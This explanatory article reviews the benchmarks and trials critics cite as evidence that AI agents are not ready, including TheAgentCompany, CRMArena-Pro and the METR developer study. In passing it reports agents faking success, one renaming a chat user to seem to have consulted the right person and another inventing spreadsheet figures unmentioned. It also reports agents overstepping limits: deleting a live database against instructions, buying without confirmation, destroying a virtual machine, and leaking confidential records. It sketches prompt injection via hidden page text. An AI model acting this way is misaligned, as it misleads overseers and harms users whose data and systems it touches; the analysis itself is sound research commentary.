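# Studies cited as evidence that AI agents are not ready: office simulations, the developer trial and the AI-run shop

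## What the critics cite and what "not ready" means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, files, email or a code editor, to take many steps towards a goal on its own. A chatbot answers a question and stops. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip expects it to search, compare prices, fill in the forms and pay. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. A year later the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, concluded that this had not happened outside programming.

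Newport argued from products that disappointed their users. Other critics argue from measurements, and they return to the same few. The most persistent of them is Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. In August 2025 Marcus (2025), in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, pointed to a Carnegie Mellon University test with failure rates of 70% "on some tasks". That wording is a little off: 70% was the share of all the test's tasks that the best agent left unfinished, and the other agents did worse. Marcus took the figure from an article on the news site Futurism by Joe Wilkins, *The Percentage of Tasks AI Agents Are Currently Failing At*, who saw in it mounting evidence of "empty tech industry promises". Conor Cawley, who wrote Tech.co's *A Fake Company Staffed Only With AI Agents Was a Total Disaster*, had an earlier round of the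 same test in front of him and decided that AI "simply isn’t ready to take over the business world". (Nobody in that test asked an agent to run a business. Each agent got one office task at a time.)

By spring 2026, critics most often cited a different figure. Marcus (2026), in *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)*, cited a test on freelance projects in which agents could adequately complete less than 4.5% of the work. He advised employers to use AI to help their existing staff.

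### The studies, in order of publication

- December 2024: Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, set agents 175 tasks in an imaginary software firm, and the best one, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished 24%; in a later version of the paper Gemini 2.5 Pro finished about 30%.
- May 2025: *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) is a test of customer-management work on which leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when they got all the information at once, and about 35% when they had to gather it over several exchanges.
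- June 2025: Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is an account by the developer of the Claude models of a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its San Francisco office; Anthropic wrote that December, when it reported on a second phase, that the first shop had lost money.
- July 2025: Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, mainly a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.
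- October 2025: Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, and human judges accepted the best agent's work, that of a system called Manus, on 2.5% of them.
- February 2026: METR (2026), the non-profit behind the July 2025 trial, published a repeat with late-2025 tools in which the raw numbers leaned towards a speedup, and warned that they were weak evidence of its size.

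People can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Anthropic wrote that its AI shopkeeper had come close to success, while Noor Al-Sibai, in *Anthropic Let an AI Agent Run a Small Shop*, took the same month of trading to show "just how bad AI is at managing things in the real world".

### Overhyped, or dangerous

Critics draw two arguments from this material, often in the same article, and they need different evidence.

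One thing critics mean by "not ready" is that agents are overhyped. They argue that companies promised digital employees, but the best agents fail at most of the tasks in a realistic test, and even a task done well is only part of somebody's job. Employers who cut staff because of the promise will therefore, they say, regret it. *Beyond the Hype*, a blog post from the United Nations University, makes only this argument. It presents the Remote Labor Index as a "reality check" for anyone who expects AI to replace remote workers within five years. Average success rates are the right evidence for this argument, which weakens as they rise.

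Marcus makes a stronger claim, that scores will not rise enough. He argues that language models imitate the words people use in doing a task without understanding the task, so their errors will persist. Agents also work through many steps, any of which can go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will get through 30 steps without a slip only about 55% of the time (0.98 to the power of 30). This assumes that every slip ruins the task and that the agent never notices and repairs one, though real agents sometimes do. Marcus and his opponents disagree mainly about whether low scores reflect the models of 2025 or language models in general. Scores on one test over time come much closer to settling this than a single low score does.

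Some critics argue that AI agents are dangerous because of how much access people give them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on its owner's computer and acts without waiting for instructions. Krebs on Security (2026) wrote that it is most useful when it has "complete access to your digital life", meaning inbox, calendar, programs and chat accounts. Marcus, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, told readers who care about their security not to use it. He worried about ordinary errors and about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, for instance in white letters on a white page. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told him that such agents operate as the user, above the protections that normally keep one application out of another's data. Milder critics agree that the access is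 dangerous but ask only for limits on it. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* compares the agent to a new hire, who should get minimum permissions and close supervision until trusted.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University make this second argument most carefully in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They start from incidents in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database against instructions and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They argue that an average success rate leaves out what a person relying on an agent most needs to know. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time on ten tasks. If one always succeeds on the same seven and fails on the other three, its owner soon learns which three to keep back. If the other has a 70% chance of succeeding on every task, its owner can never tell which attempt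 will go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averaging over the tasks. The first agent gets a perfect score of 1, and the second gets 0.16. They also measure whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, because people will check an overconfident agent too little. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large recent gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

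The charge that agents are overhyped and the charge that they are dangerous conflict at one point. Marcus compares OpenClaw to AutoGPT, a 2023 agent that worked so badly that people gave up on it before it could do much harm. People don't trust an agent with their passwords for long if it fails at nearly everything. The danger is greatest when an agent is good enough to keep using but too erratic to leave unsupervised, so higher scores can weaken the charge of hype while making the charge of danger more pressing. Marcus combined the two charges in 2025 when he wrote that agents "shouldn’t be trusted with your calendar let alone your credit cards".

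Most of the studies that critics cite measure average success, so they mainly address whether agents are overhyped. Two are also relevant to the argument that agents are dangerous. In the shop study, an agent ran a real business with real customers, and CRMArena-Pro found that agents had little sense of which information was confidential.

### How the tests produce their numbers

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, turns some of that text into actions, feeds the results back, and supplies memory, instructions and a loop that runs until the work is done. Every score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. Xu and colleagues ran all their models in one scaffold, the open-source OpenHands, which gave each a browser, a code editor and a command line, so that differences between scores would come from the models. Becker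 and colleagues left open the possibility that better scaffolding alone would have turned the slowdown they measured into a speedup.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. One task in TheAgentCompany is to fill in a section of an American tax form from files on the company's server. The agent earns five points if all 16 answers are right, and three more if it has asked the correct finance director about two ambiguous questions. An agent that fills in the form perfectly but never writes to the director gets five of the eight points. This adds nothing to its completion rate, which is the share of tasks it finishes entirely. Its partial-credit score for the task is about 31%, half its fraction of the points, because the other half of the mark is reserved for full completion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a completion rate of 24.0% and a partial-credit score of 34.4%,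 so two accurate reports of the same test can differ by ten percentage points.

Results also depend on who grades the work. In TheAgentCompany, programs check most of the steps and a language model judges the vaguer ones. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare the agent's files with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept them. This test is much stricter than a checklist, since work can meet every item in a brief and still look amateurish. Mazeika and colleagues call the share of work that passes the "automation rate".

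The developer study, by contrast, is a randomized controlled trial. Developers listed a total of 246 real tasks waiting in software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each one. If the developers had chosen, they might have kept AI for the easiest or hardest tasks, and a difference in time could have come from the tasks as much as from AI. Becker and colleagues report how much longer or shorter tasks took on average with AI allowed than without it, as a percentage, after adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take. A result of +19% means that work that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it allowed.

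The first trial covered only 16 developers and 246 tasks, so its result would shift by chance if someone ran it again. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of a study, a set share of the ranges (usually 95%) would contain the true value. METR's interval for the first trial runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI. The whole range is above zero, which suggests a slowdown, but the true effect could be trivial or severe. In the repeat, the developers who came back took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. That range includes zero, so AI may have made no difference. These intervals account only for chance. They don't correct for the many developers who refused to join the repeat because they did not want to work without AI.

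### Assistance and autonomy

In the developer trial, a person remained in charge. The developers decided whether and when to use AI, read what it produced, and answered for the result when a colleague reviewed it. The trial therefore measured assistance, while the Remote Labor Index tests autonomy, which means finishing a piece of work with no person correcting it along the way. The trial's 19% and the index's 2.5% measure different things, and either could change without the other, though critics often cite them side by side as though they measured one shortcoming. A tool that is useless on its own may save an expert hours, and an agent that works more slowly than a person may still be worth having if nobody needs to supervise it.

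The slowdown bears on autonomy indirectly. If skilled people lose time checking and repairing an AI's output, that output was not good enough to use unchecked. But this is an inference about early-2025 tools in large, old projects with strict standards, and supporting it requires evidence of where the developers' time went. By the time the trial was repeated, the line between assisted and autonomous work had begun to blur, as some developers set an agent going and did unrelated work while it ran.

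### Four questions for every case

"Not ready" is an incomplete phrase until someone adds for what, and compared with whom. Four questions fill it in.

The studies tested different kinds of work, such as an office task with a checklist, a month of shopkeeping and a freelancer's commission. The headline number alone doesn't show which kind a result refers to.

The studies judge AI by different standards. The developer trial compared developers using AI with the same developers working without it. The Remote Labor Index compares AI work with a paid professional's finished work. TheAgentCompany scores agents against a list of checkpoints. Anthropic measured its shop by its balance, with no human-run shop for comparison.

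The critics' percentages depend on which model was tested and when. Cawley's 24% and Wilkins's 30% come from the same benchmark but different models. Marcus's "less than 4.5%" appeared in April 2026 without a model or date, and the best score on the same index was 2.5% when it was released six months earlier. Developers replace their models several times a year, so a percentage without a model and date soon becomes misleading.

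Researchers are often stricter than the people who quote them about what conclusions a study's design allows. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results do not imply that AI is useless in other realistic settings, or that later models would fail to speed up the same developers. In a post about how it presented the trial, METR (2025) said it expected the developers' misjudgment of AI's effect to hold in more settings than the 19% slowdown. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR considered giving its main chart a title about overestimation alone. It kept the slowdown in the title because it had measured one, and added the developers' experience and the size of their projects to the chart so that fewer readers would take the result as a verdict on AI in general.

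## Office tasks in a simulated company: TheAgentCompany

The 70% failure rate that Marcus and others quoted comes from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in 2024 with independent contributors. Anyone can run it on their own computer and set an agent to work in it. Xu and colleagues built it in response to a disagreement between people who predicted that AI could automate most human work within a couple of years and people who doubted that language models could reason at all. The researchers thought the two sides were so far apart partly because nobody had a good measure of how much ordinary office work an agent could do.

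To choose the work, the researchers used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. They multiplied the number of people in each occupation by its median salary and dropped jobs that need a lot of physical work, such as nursing. They chose to simulate a software company because it let them cover managers' and finance tasks as well as programming. Twenty students, engineers and project managers then spent about 3,000 hours over two months writing 175 tasks, drawing on O*NET's lists, their own experience in similar jobs and brainstorming with language models.

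The simulated company uses four free programs in place of commercial ones. GitLab stores code, as GitHub does, and OwnCloud stores files and office documents, as Google Drive does. The staff track projects in Plane and message each other in RocketChat. The agent works on a sealed-off computer, and scripts set up the starting state for each task, so every model starts under the same conditions.

The agent also has 17 colleagues, each with a name, an age, a job and usually a list of responsibilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes their chat messages. In one task the agent had to arrange a meeting between Emily Zhou, who was free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang, who was free only on Thursday. It messaged both and got them to agree on Thursday at 10:30. In another, a colleague's equipment request went over the department's budget, and the agent talked the colleague into a shorter list.

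### One task from instruction to score

One project-management task concerns a sprint, a short fixed period in which a software team works through a list of jobs. The agent has to close one sprint for a database product and report on it. The grading program splits the work into five checkpoints worth eight points, and Xu and colleagues describe a run that went like this:

- The agent found the unfinished jobs in Plane and moved them to the next sprint (2 points out of 2).
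- It messaged the people responsible for those jobs on RocketChat (1 out of 1).
- It downloaded the product's code from GitLab but failed to run the script that calculates how much of the code the team's tests cover (1 out of 2).
- It never wrote the summary report or uploaded it to OwnCloud (0 out of 2).
- With no report, it had nothing to revise after feedback from the simulated project manager (0 out of 1).

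The partial-credit formula is

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent earned every point, otherwise 0).

Here the score is 0.5 × 4/8 + 0, or 25%. An agent that earned seven of the eight points would score about 44%, and one that earned all eight would score 100%.

The formula can also be used to work backwards from the published averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 24.0% of the tasks and scored 34.4% with partial credit, which implies that it earned about 45% of all the available points, and only about 27% of the points on tasks it failed to finish. On average, then, most of the work on those unfinished tasks still had to be done.

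### Scores by model and version

In December 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far ahead of the other nine models. It was also among the most expensive, at $6.34 per task, or about $26 per finished task. It took nearly 30 steps (calls to the model) per task. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.79 per task, or about $7 per finished task, but it finished fewer than half as many tasks as Claude. It averaged 40 steps, some of them in loops or aimless browsing. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged fewer than 15, apparently because it was better at giving up early on tasks beyond its ability.

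Xu and colleagues added newer models in the later version of the paper, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. In *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) then ran six models on the same 175 tasks. They first rewrote the instructions and grading scripts so that agents could use ready-made commands as well as a browser.

| Published | Model | Set-up | Completed | With partial credit |
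|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenHands 0.14.2 | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | OpenHands 0.14.2 | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands 0.14.2 | 24.0% | 34.4% |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands 0.28.1 | 26.3% | 36.4% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenHands 0.28.1 | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | Adapted tasks, browser | 40.0% | 50.2% |
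| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Adapted tasks, handed the right commands | 48.0% | 57.3% |

The rise from 24% to 30% can't be attributed to newer models alone, because the 2025 models also ran in a newer release of the OpenHands scaffold. The October 2025 scores are also harder to compare because the adapted tasks differ slightly from the originals. Even so, the best completion rate through a browser rose from 24% to 40% in ten months. Costs also fell, and GPT-5 cost $2.20 per task, or $5.50 per completed task.

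### Where the agents failed

Agents did best on tasks that most people would not find easiest. For each version of the paper, the table shows how many tasks of each kind the best agent finished.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69 | 21 | 26 |
| Human resources | 29 | 7 | 10 |
| Project management | 28 | 10 | 11 |
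| Administration | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Data science | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Finance | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The best agents finished over a third of the programming tasks but almost none of the finance ones, even though programming takes people years to learn and filling in a spreadsheet from other people's notes does not. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers have concentrated on coding, which has famous benchmarks and plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative and financial records private. The gains between the two versions were mostly in software and human resources. There were none in finance and data science, but those two categories have only 26 tasks in total, too few to conclude much.

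Agents also did worse on tasks involving OwnCloud, the file store with the online office suite. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished nine of the 70 OwnCloud tasks and 44 of the other 105, about 42%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished seven of the 70 and 35 of the 105. Some of this gap must reflect the kind of work people do with office documents, but some of it came from the website itself. OwnCloud sometimes shows a pop-up inviting the user to install its phone app, and agents got stuck on it, where a person would click the cross in the corner.

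Other failures had less to do with the browser. One task asked for answers in a file called answer.docx. An office worker would have known to make a Word document, but the agent wrote plain text into a file of that name. In another task, an agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent never contacted her and treated the task as done. CRMArena-Pro measures this weakness in longer exchanges more directly, and newer models still show it. Turing, which built a test called CompanyBench from the work of real businesses, found that models often stop once they have the right number and skip the messages and project updates the task also requires.

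In the most worrying failure, an agent couldn't find the person it had to question on RocketChat, so it renamed another user to match. This matters little in a simulated company, but in a real one, a manager reading the chat log would believe that the agent had consulted the right person. A failure that looks like a success is much harder to catch than one where the agent stops at a pop-up.

### What flatters the agents and what handicaps them

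Several features of the test make agents look better than they would in a real office. Xu and colleagues needed tasks a program could grade, so they mostly wrote ones with a clear goal and a definite end, and they left out creative work such as designing a system or thinking up a product. The instructions are also unusually complete. Those for the tax-form task give the location of every file the agent needs and the name of the finance director it should ask. A real manager would more likely say "can you do the R&D credit form?" and expect the employee to work out the rest.

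Automatic marking can also score agents too highly. In an August 2025 research update, METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed tests written by a project's maintainers 38% of the time. METR concluded that such scoring overestimates what agents can do, because code may pass every test and still lack documentation or be too messy to accept. METR used different tasks, but a checkpoint such as "the summary appeared in the right channel" has the same weakness.

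The simulated colleagues probably help the agents more than they hurt them. They run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are always available and patient with questions, though they can get facts wrong. When one of them, Alex, recommended Chen Xinyi, he described her as a member of the frontend team, but the company's staff list has her as the human resources manager. The same model also judges the vaguer checkpoints. It may have graded agents running on Claude more generously, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still overtook the Claude models.

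The company is also much tidier than a real one. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which presents a rival test, points out that TheAgentCompany creates or resets its environment for each task and holds only the systems and data that the tasks need. It has no history of past operations, and its employees don't see different parts of the business. Results from Esfandiarpoor and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. They added tasks on Azure, Microsoft's real cloud-computing service, which has many more functions than the simulated firm's four programs. The best models completed nine out of ten simple Azure tasks, such as deleting a particular resource. But on seven harder ones, such as repairing a broken application, no model completed more than one. Models fixed the most common cause of a fault without checking that it was the cause, and often didn't test whether the repair had worked. GPT-5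 irreversibly deleted a virtual machine by mistake. Seven tasks is a very small sample, but they look more like the work a company would want an engineer to do.

Other features, chiefly the scaffold, also handicap the agents. In the first version, all ten models worked through OpenHands, whose browser gave agents so much trouble. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation. The choice of scaffold can matter a lot. In the later version, GPT-4o alone in OpenHands finished 8.6% of the tasks, while a scaffold called OWL, running GPT-4o together with OpenAI's o3-mini, finished 4%.

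Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested how much of the agents' difficulty came from using a browser. They used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to let agents call each program's functions directly instead of clicking through web pages. Claude Opus 4.1 finished 31.4% of the tasks with a browser, 39.4% when it had to search for the right commands among more than 18,000, and 48.0% when the researchers gave it the few it needed. The last figure overstates what the model can do, since choosing the commands is part of the job. GPT-5 went from 40.0% to 42.3% and 44.6%. The browser therefore held some models back much more than others, but even the best setup left more than half the tasks unfinished.

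Xu and colleagues didn't record how ordinary workers perform on a single attempt, so the paper has no human score to compare with the agents' 24%. Tasks take people anywhere from ten minutes to several hours, and hiring enough workers with the right backgrounds would have cost too much. People did complete every task while the team was building the test, to make sure each was possible. Readers usually compare the 24% with an imagined employee who finishes everything.

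In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with people. They took some of the tasks from TheAgentCompany, wrote others in the same format to cover writing and design, and gave the resulting 16 tasks to 48 freelancers, three per task. Four agents attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, OpenHands running GPT-4o, and OpenHands running Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. On tasks that both finished, agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39.

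People were clearly better than the agents at this work, though the sample is too small to show what a typical employee would score on all 175 tasks. Wang and colleagues also found agents taking shortcuts again. One agent couldn't read figures from scanned bills, so it invented plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it.

### From "nuanced" to "total disaster"

Xu and colleagues called their result a "nuanced picture". Agents could do a good portion of the simpler tasks alone, but not the longer, harder ones. The researchers warned against using the test to judge whether any particular job was at risk of full automation, because it covered only some of the tasks in each occupation. Critics fairly cite the paper for its statement that, even in a simplified setting, these agents were far from able to do most of the jobs a person does.

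Cawley's "total disaster" headline for Tech.co presented an agent's score on separate office tasks as the collapse of a business. Language models played all the staff, but only one agent was being tested, and the others were there to answer its questions.

The standard of comparison also changed. Xu and colleagues compared ten models with one another and were struck by how fast they were improving and getting cheaper. Cawley and Wilkins compared the best of them with a worker who never fails. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the second makes the results look disastrous, and nobody had tested whether a human worker would complete every task. The best score had risen between the two articles, which a reader of both could easily have missed.

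The critics were right that in early 2025 agents could not be trusted to do office work unsupervised. How useful an agent is at a 30% completion rate depends on how easily someone can catch the tasks it fails, which the test doesn't measure.

### Newer models and newer tests

Nobody appears to have published a score for any 2026 model on TheAgentCompany. OpenTrain AI, a site that tracks whether AI research code still works, recorded in May 2026 that the official public results were last updated on 11 November 2025. Models from the summer of 2025 have the highest scores so far, which they achieved on the adapted tasks.

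The closest thing to a rerun of TheAgentCompany uses a different set of office tasks, called WorkBench. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles, June 2026) returned to this test from March 2024. GPT-4, the best agent in 2024, had completed 43% of the tasks and done some unintended harm on 26%, such as emailing the wrong person. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 89% and did unintended harm on 2.5%. Styles notes that the best models still make some basic mistakes. WorkBench may well be easier than TheAgentCompany, so this doesn't show that a 2026 model would complete 90% of TheAgentCompany's tasks, but it is unlikely that one would still complete only 30%.

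Newer tests set longer and more specialised work. APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data made by human experts. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes a test of 480 tasks, divided equally between investment banking, law and management consulting. The agent gets a request and a folder of files and must produce something like a financial analysis or a legal memo, which passes or fails as a whole against a hidden list of criteria. In January 2026 Mercor's researchers (2026) reported a best score of 24.0% on a single attempt, from Gemini 3 Flash, the same score Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned in TheAgentCompany a year earlier. By the autumn of 2026 Mercor's *APEX newsletter* page showed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, give or take 4.3 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%.

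Scores did not rise steadily between those dates. Mercor announced Gemini 3.5 Flash as the leader with 49.6%, and its *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* later named Claude Opus 5 as the new leader with 43.5%. The lower leading score suggests that Mercor had changed the tasks or the marking in between. It published a revised version, APEX-Agents 1.1, in September 2026. Some of the climb from 24% to 82% may therefore come from the revision, though probably not most of it.

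For that revision, Mercor (2026) also ran each task four times. On some tasks, a model searched the company's messages and sorted out a confusing instruction in one run but didn't search them in another. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the top models, passing all four attempts on 56.3% of the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues want tests to measure consistency, and the four-run score comes closer to doing that than a single attempt.

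Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of work. A centre at the University of California, Berkeley leads it with funding from Snorkel AI, and its tasks include laying out a circuit board, extracting financial data from an American company's annual report and working out legal fees from a billing register. Programs, not language models, check each result against a hidden reference answer. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard in late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9% of the 122 public tasks. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each finished 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. With partial credit Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4%, so its failed runs had often completed much of the task, unlike those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on TheAgentCompany in 2024. The two tests calculate partial credit differently, so this comparison is loose. The leaderboard did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2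 or GPT-6.2 Astra, though both had been released.

Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents but finished 40.2% of Agents' Last Exam. It led WorkplaceAgents, another test of professional work that Snorkel AI lists, with 21.2%. The scaffolds may have differed, but most of the gap between 82% and 21% must come from differences in the tasks and in how strictly the answers are graded.

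## Sales and service tasks over several turns: CRMArena-Pro

Many companies record their dealings with customers in a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a shared database of contacts, orders, complaints, sales calls and price quotes. In May 2025 the research division of Salesforce, which sells the best-known CRM, published *CRMArena-Pro*, a test of how well agents do the work of sales and service staff in such a system. In its best-known result, agents' success rate fell from about 58% to about 35% when they had to get information from a simulated customer.

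TheAgentCompany showed agents neglecting to contact the right colleague, but it didn't test the same tasks without the need for contact. The Salesforce researchers ran their tasks with and without a conversation, so they could measure how much the conversation lowered the agents' performance.

### Two invented companies in a real system

The researchers used GPT-4o to invent the records of two companies and loaded them into working Salesforce accounts. One company sells to other businesses and has 29,101 records, while the other sells to consumers and has 54,569. Twenty professionals who used Salesforce several times a day each spent about an hour trying sample tasks in one of the accounts. They rated the data realistic or very realistic in 66.7% of cases for the first company and 62.3% for the second.

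CRMArena-Pro has 19 kinds of task, each with 100 examples per company, which makes 3,800 examples across its two companies. Another 480 requests for confidential information bring the total to 4,280.

The 19 kinds of task test four skills. Workflow execution means applying a company's rules for passing work on, such as deciding which salesperson gets a new lead (a possible customer). Policy compliance means checking something, such as a price quote, against the company's rules. The other two skills are finding answers in text, such as help articles, emails or transcripts of sales calls, and doing calculations with a database, for instance to find which service agent closes cases fastest.

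Nine models attempted the tasks in a simple scaffold called ReAct, in which the model writes a line of reasoning and then takes one action, either a database query or a message. For most tasks the answer had to match the correct one exactly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a preview version from March 2025, did best in three of the four settings, and OpenAI's o1 beat it by 0.4 points in the other. These are Gemini's success rates:

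| Skill | Kinds of task | Business company, single-turn | Business company, multi-turn | Consumer company, single-turn | Consumer company, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow execution | 2 | 83.0% | 54.5% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Policy compliance | 4 | 41.0% | 27.0% | 42.0% | 25.8% |
| Text | 5 | 34.7% | 20.7% | 36.2% | 19.8% |
| Database | 8 | 57.6% | 38.3% | 64.9% | 35.9% |
| Average of the four skills | 19 | 54.1% | 35.1% | 58.3% | 30.0% |

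The headline drop of 23 points compares Gemini's single-turn score for the consumer company (58%) with its multi-turn score for the business company (35%). Gemini's score dropped 28 points for the consumer company and 19 for the business one, so the headline figure isn't badly misleading. The averages also give each skill the same weight, so two kinds of workflow task count as much as eight kinds of database task. If every kind of task counted equally, Gemini's single-turn averages for the two companies would be about 51% and 55%.

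The workflow scores of 83% and 90% show that an agent from early 2025 could apply a clear rule to a database fairly dependably, and they are the test's best evidence for automating some of this work. But workflow scores also fell the most when the agent had to work through a conversation, from 90% to 40% for the consumer company.

One of the tasks, choosing a salesperson for a new lead in Oregon, shows why. The company's rule is to find the sales territory that includes the lead's state, pick the person there with the most accepted quotes, and break any tie in favour of whoever has the fewest open leads. In the single-turn version, the agent gets the question, the rule and the state in one message and only has to run a few queries. In the multi-turn version, the simulated customer knows the rule and the state but is told to reveal information gradually. The agent may start with only a question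 about who should take the lead. It has to realise that a rule exists and ask for it, and it fails if it just picks somebody plausible.

The researchers read 20 of Gemini's failed conversations. In nine of them the agent never got all the information it needed, and in one the simulated customer was at fault. Models that asked more questions tended to do better overall.

### Requests the agent should refuse

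An agent that deals with customers can usually see records that no customer should. The researchers therefore wrote requests that the agent should refuse, asking for other customers' details (such as a phone number or an order), internal figures (such as how long sales take to close) and company knowledge (such as the criteria for choosing which leads to pursue). GPT-4o judged whether the agent had refused.

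With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 2.9% of these requests, and most refused fewer than 1%. The researchers then added rules telling the agents to decline each type of request. In the single-turn setting for the business company, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, while its success on two kinds of ordinary customer question fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

The new rules' effect on task success varied a lot between models. GPT-4o-mini went from never refusing to refusing 62.9% of the time with no drop in task success, which was only 8.5% before the rules were added. In conversation, Gemini 2.0 Flash's task success fell from 26.1% to 15.1%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got slightly better at the tasks but still refused almost nothing. The rules also helped most models less in conversation than in a single turn.

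The near-zero figure that critics usually quote is weaker evidence than the result with the added rules, because nobody had told those agents that anything was confidential, and a sensible company would limit what a customer-facing agent can read. With the added rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro was explicitly instructed to decline and still failed to refuse about three times in four. Some of those failures may not have been leaks, since the judge marked an agent down for anything short of a clear refusal, including an unsuccessful attempt to find the answer, but no company could rely on a written instruction that works only about a quarter of the time.

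### Why models get lost

In CRMArena-Pro the agent has to work out what is missing, ask for it, remember the answers and use the database, and the scores don't measure these skills separately. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), by two researchers at Salesforce and two at Microsoft, isolated the effect of receiving information in pieces. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, covering six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers ran each of 15 models ten times on each instruction in each setting, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

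In one of the arithmetic problems, a boy called Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that is given all this at once can subtract the eight that melt each hour from the 20 he makes, divide 60 by the remaining 12, and answer five hours.

In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The second adds that he is fighting his sister, the third gives the rate of 20 an hour, the fourth gives the target of 60, and the fifth mentions the melting. The problem looks complete after the fourth message, and a model that answers then will get three hours. It should start again after the fifth message. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might add 1.2 hours to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in three hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. That total leaves out the snowballs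 that melt while Jay makes the replacements.

Splitting an instruction might lose some of its meaning, so Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces in a single message, as a list. The models scored 95.1% as well on the lists as on the original instructions. When the pieces came one at a time, performance fell by an average of 39% of the original score. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.2 to 64.3 on the arithmetic problems and from 97.8 to 36.3 on tasks that required writing commands for other software. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause a drop.

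The researchers also measured ability and reliability separately. They defined a model's ability as its score in its better runs (the 90th percentile of the ten), and its unreliability as the gap between that score and its score in its worse runs (the 10th percentile). In the split conversations, ability fell by 16%, but unreliability more than doubled. On average, about 50 points separated the best and worst attempts at the same instruction. The models could often still do the work, but their success on a given try depended heavily on chance.

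Laban and colleagues found several causes of this. Models offered full solutions too early, filled the gaps with guesses, and then built on their wrong answers. They gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between. They also wrote long replies containing assumptions that they later treated as the user's requests. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

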